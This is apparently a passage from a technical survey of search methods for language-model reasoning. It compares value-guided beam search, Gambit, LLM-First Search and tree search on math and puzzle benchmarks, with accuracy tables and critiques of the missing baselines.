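To train the value model, the researchers collected reasoning chains from four DeepSeek models, cut them at random points and had the smallest model finish them. They labelled about 2.5 million results as right, wrong or unfinished. The value model learned to predict the label, and the probability it assigns to "right" is the score.

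With a budget of *N* chains, the search keeps *N*/2 states, writes two next blocks for each, and keeps the best *N*/2 of the results. Wang and colleagues call this a beam width of 2, but in the terms used here, *k* is 2 and *b* is *N*/2. With larger budgets, they split the search into separate subtrees. A vote over the finished chains, weighted by score, then selects the answer. The table gives average accuracy on four competition sets of 30 problems each, from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

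| Proposer | Budget *N* | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

For the smallest model, Wang and colleagues also tried a vote over independent chains, using the same value model to weight the votes. This reached 43.2%. Weighting the votes therefore accounts for 3.5 of the 6 points gained, and search accounts for the other 2.5, or three problems out of 120. Search brought no comparable benefit when the program returned the highest-scoring chain instead of taking a vote. Choosing blocks at random gave lower accuracy than choosing them with the value model.

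The gain was smallest for the 14B model, and on AIME 2025 it did worse with search (59.6%) than with a majority vote (67.0%). Wang and colleagues suspect that its chains differ too much from those of the 1.5B model, which finished all the training examples. The budgets also differ between rows of the table, so we can't separate the effect of a stronger proposer from that of a smaller search.

Search may help partly because more chains reach an answer before the length limit. Up to half of the 1.5B model's chains reached the limit without an answer. The value model learned to treat an unfinished chain as a failure, so it should favour chains that are likely to finish. With search, the average response shrank from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens.

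A response of that length has only about three blocks, so the search has few opportunities to drop a good chain. Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024 and found that 4,096 worked best at all three budgets they tested. Accuracy fell with smaller blocks, as one would expect if frequent scoring interrupts chains before the model has corrected its mistakes.

### Gambit

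Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, cut at blank lines but remove chains much more gradually. Their algorithm, Gambit, works as follows:

1. The model writes 256 chains in parallel.
2. After each step, a small network scores the chain from 0 to 1, and the program updates the chain's average score.
3. At regular intervals, the program ranks the chains, stops the 16 with the lowest averages and copies the 16 with the highest. Each original and its copy then continue separately, so the pool stays at 256.
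4. During a warm-up, no chain can be copied. The warm-up lasts until the chain has written 12,000 tokens, and a new copy has to write 12,000 tokens of its own before the program can copy it in turn. This is because early scores are noisy.
5. When 256 chains have finished, or none are still running, the answers go to a vote weighted by score, with later steps counting for more.

The paper gives the interval in step 3 as 200 steps in one place and 200 tokens in another, which matters to anyone reimplementing it.

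A plain beam search with two candidates per state drops half of its pool in every round. Gambit drops one sixteenth and ranks chains by their average score over all steps, so one bad paragraph rarely ends a chain. However, averaging over hundreds of paragraphs also dilutes the effect of a serious error.

Gambit also guards against filling the pool with copies of the top chains. When the graphics processor runs out of memory, the program stops the lowest-ranked chain that is still running, but keeps counting it as part of the pool until its rank falls low enough for normal removal. Otherwise, the program would fill the empty place with a copy of a top chain, run out of memory again, and repeat the process.

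The scorer is only partly a form of self-evaluation, because it uses information from the model without prompting the model for an evaluation. It is a separately trained two-layer network that turns the model's hidden state at the end of each step, the list of numbers in its last layer, into a score. The network may detect signs of error that prompting the model would not reveal, but it can't detect a mistake that leaves no trace in the hidden state. It also needs training data and access to the model's internals. However, it takes very little time to run. In one timed run, scoring and managing the search took less than 1% of the running time.

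Yang and colleagues compared Gambit with a majority vote over 256 independent chains and with two methods, DeepConf and STEP, that stop unpromising chains without replacing them. STEP used the same scorer as Gambit. The last column shows how many fewer tokens Gambit generated than the majority vote.

| Model | Problems | Majority vote | DeepConf | STEP | Gambit | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
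| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT 2024 | 50.8% | 58.3% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | HMMT 2024 | 55.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 85.8% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 58.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | HMMT 2024 | 56.7% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 68.3% |

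The paper highlights Gambit's largest gains over the pruning methods on HMMT 2024 and AIME 2025, both with Qwen3-4B. Gambit scored 6.7 points higher than DeepConf on HMMT 2024 and 3.3 points higher than STEP on AIME 2025. Its lead over STEP on HMMT 2024 was 3.3 points, and it tied with DeepConf on AIME 2025. Each competition has 30 problems, so 6.7 points is two problems and 3.3 is one. The largest saving in tokens compared with the majority vote was 68.5%, for Phi-4 on HMMT 2025.

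The consistency of the results is more convincing than any single gain. Across three models and five sets of problems, Gambit was more accurate than STEP in 12 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other three, with an average lead of 1.4 points. It generated fewer tokens in 13 of the 15 but took longer in 10. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison for two of the models with a different trained scorer, and Gambit was more accurate in all ten comparisons.

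Yang and colleagues did not test an important baseline, a vote over 256 independent chains weighted by Gambit's scorer. In the value-guided experiment, a vote of that kind produced more than half of the improvement without any search. The lead over STEP is therefore better evidence for branching than the larger lead over the majority vote. Yang and colleagues also report testing different settings on AIME 2025. If they used those tests to choose the settings, the results on that set are slightly inflated.

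### Two problems up close

Yang and colleagues motivated the method with problem 27 of AIME 2025. They paused 64 reasoning chains midway and ranked them. Independent chains reached the right answer 6.2% of the time, compared with 87.5% for 64 continuations of the top-ranked prefix.

All 64 continuations share one prefix, so they test only one choice by the scorer. Suppose that good prefixes lead to the right answer 87.5% of the time and the rest never do. A success rate of 6.2% would then mean that about 7% of the prefixes are good. Picking prefixes at random would give the same result on about one such problem in 14, and no success on the others. Yang and colleagues mention a similar rise on problem 12, from 1.6% to 39.1%, but measuring how often the scorer picks well requires results on whole sets of problems, not examples chosen as illustrations.

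Problem 12 is a better example of late correction. Two perpendicular diameters and 25 random chords divide a disk, and the task is to find the expected number of regions. The disk starts as one region, the diameters add 3, and each chord adds 8 on average, so the answer is 204. One of the highest-ranked chains left out the initial region and gave 203.

A copy that had branched off late in that chain first made the same mistake. It then tested its formula on a disk with no chords, got 3 regions instead of 4, and corrected its answer from 203 to 204. An evaluator that dropped the copy for writing 203 would have done so just before the correction.

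In the weighted vote, 204 won by 24.02 to 21.81. The copy contributed only 0.63, so 204 would have won without it. About 16% of Gambit's finished chains were right, compared with 6.6% of 512 independent chains, whose majority vote chose a wrong answer.

### A model that controls its own search

Beam search widens and deepens on a fixed schedule, whereas *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) lets the model decide when to continue from the current state and when to switch to another path. At each state, a program lists the legal moves and prompts the model to choose. If the model continues, it scores every move, takes the best and stores the rest in a queue. If it switches, the program returns to the highest-scoring move in the queue.

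They tested the method on Sudoku and on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target and the quantity of numbers can vary. The beam search in the table kept five states. The Monte Carlo tree search results are for its best overall setting.

| Model and method | Countdown, 5 numbers | Countdown, 7 numbers | Sudoku, 4×4 | Sudoku, 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, beam search | 9.5% | 0% | 53.7% | 0% |
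| GPT-4o, Monte Carlo tree search | 60.0% | 32.6% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, LLM-First Search | 63.2% | 47.4% | 96.8% | 2.2% |
| o3-mini, Monte Carlo tree search | 69.5% | 41.1% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| o3-mini, LLM-First Search | 70.5% | 79.0% | 96.8% | 25.3% |

Beam search did badly, which Herr and colleagues attribute to its inability to backtrack. Monte Carlo tree search could backtrack but was very sensitive to the constant that controls exploration. With GPT-4o on the small Sudoku grids, raising that constant from 0.5 to 1 cut the success rate from 100% to 2.2%. LLM-First Search has no such constant to tune.

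The percentages are consistent with only about 19 puzzles per column, each run five times, so the small differences mean little. The large leads with o3-mini are more interesting, because OpenAI trained that model to reason at length. It can work through a chain of reasoning before each decision about the search, so the method combines search inside a chain with search outside it. But Herr and colleagues did not report how many puzzles o3-mini solves by reasoning alone. Their experiment therefore supports letting a reasoning model run the search, but does not show that the model needs the search.

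### Does an outside search still pay?

The argument against using beam search with these models is that they can learn in training what the search would find. Wei and colleagues describe how developers turn solutions found by tree search into training data, so that the model later produces similar reasoning without the search. They also note that strong models already overthink simple questions, and a search multiplies the wasted computation.

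Results from the value-guided study fit this view. A single chain from the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, was 60.8% accurate, about the same as the 14B model with a search budget of 64. A single chain from OpenAI's o4-mini reached 69.8%, higher than any of the searches. A better-trained model can make up for a lack of search. The same figures can support the opposite view, since search made the 14B model about as accurate as one almost 50 times its size.

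The argument for search is that independent chains can't build on each other's progress. If one of 256 chains has reached a promising route after 12,000 tokens, Gambit gives that route extra computation, while majority voting doesn't. Gambit's results against STEP support this argument, at least for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

Cotnareanu and colleagues argue that a well-designed search can beat training a model to reason at length. Their method searches for the unstated commonsense facts needed to answer true-or-false questions. A logic program scores each step, mainly by how many combinations of true and false statements remain possible, and the method then chooses an answer by a vote over all completed paths. With this search, Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-following model, scored 88% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, and 84% on QUAIL, a reading comprehension set.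 GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, scored 82% and 80% with self-consistency. The comparison doesn't control for computation, and it supports search with a calculated score rather than search in which the model judges its own steps.

How the search divides its compute among branches also affects accuracy. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) used Monte Carlo tree search with a trained value network and Llama 2 7B, which is not a long-reasoning model. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem to 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000, because the larger searches concentrated too much on a few favoured branches. Best-of-32 reached 53.4% with 3,500 tokens.

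Ugadiarov and colleagues fixed this mainly with sequential halving, which gives every candidate step the same number of trials, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats with the rest. With eight candidates and 24 trials, each candidate gets one trial in the first round, the remaining four get two each, and the last two get four each. At the largest budget, the new version reached 58.4%. Like Gambit, sequential halving removes candidates gradually and uses the freed computation on those that remain.

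None of these studies compares a single longer chain, a weighted vote over independent chains, and a search using the same model and the same amount of computation for each. That comparison would show whether the gains come from searching or just from using more computation and weighting the answers. It would also need a current model, because the proposers in the Gambit and value-guided experiments are small and o3-mini dates from early 2025, so the existing results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

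Search may also be useful during training, even if users stop running it afterwards. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) has the model explore trees of solutions during reinforcement learning, with more effort on harder problems and a bonus for branches that differ from their siblings. This raised the share of mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reviews such methods and finds few that build search into the training loop itself. Most of these branch only where the model is uncertain about the next token, so the text doesn't first have to be divided into steps.
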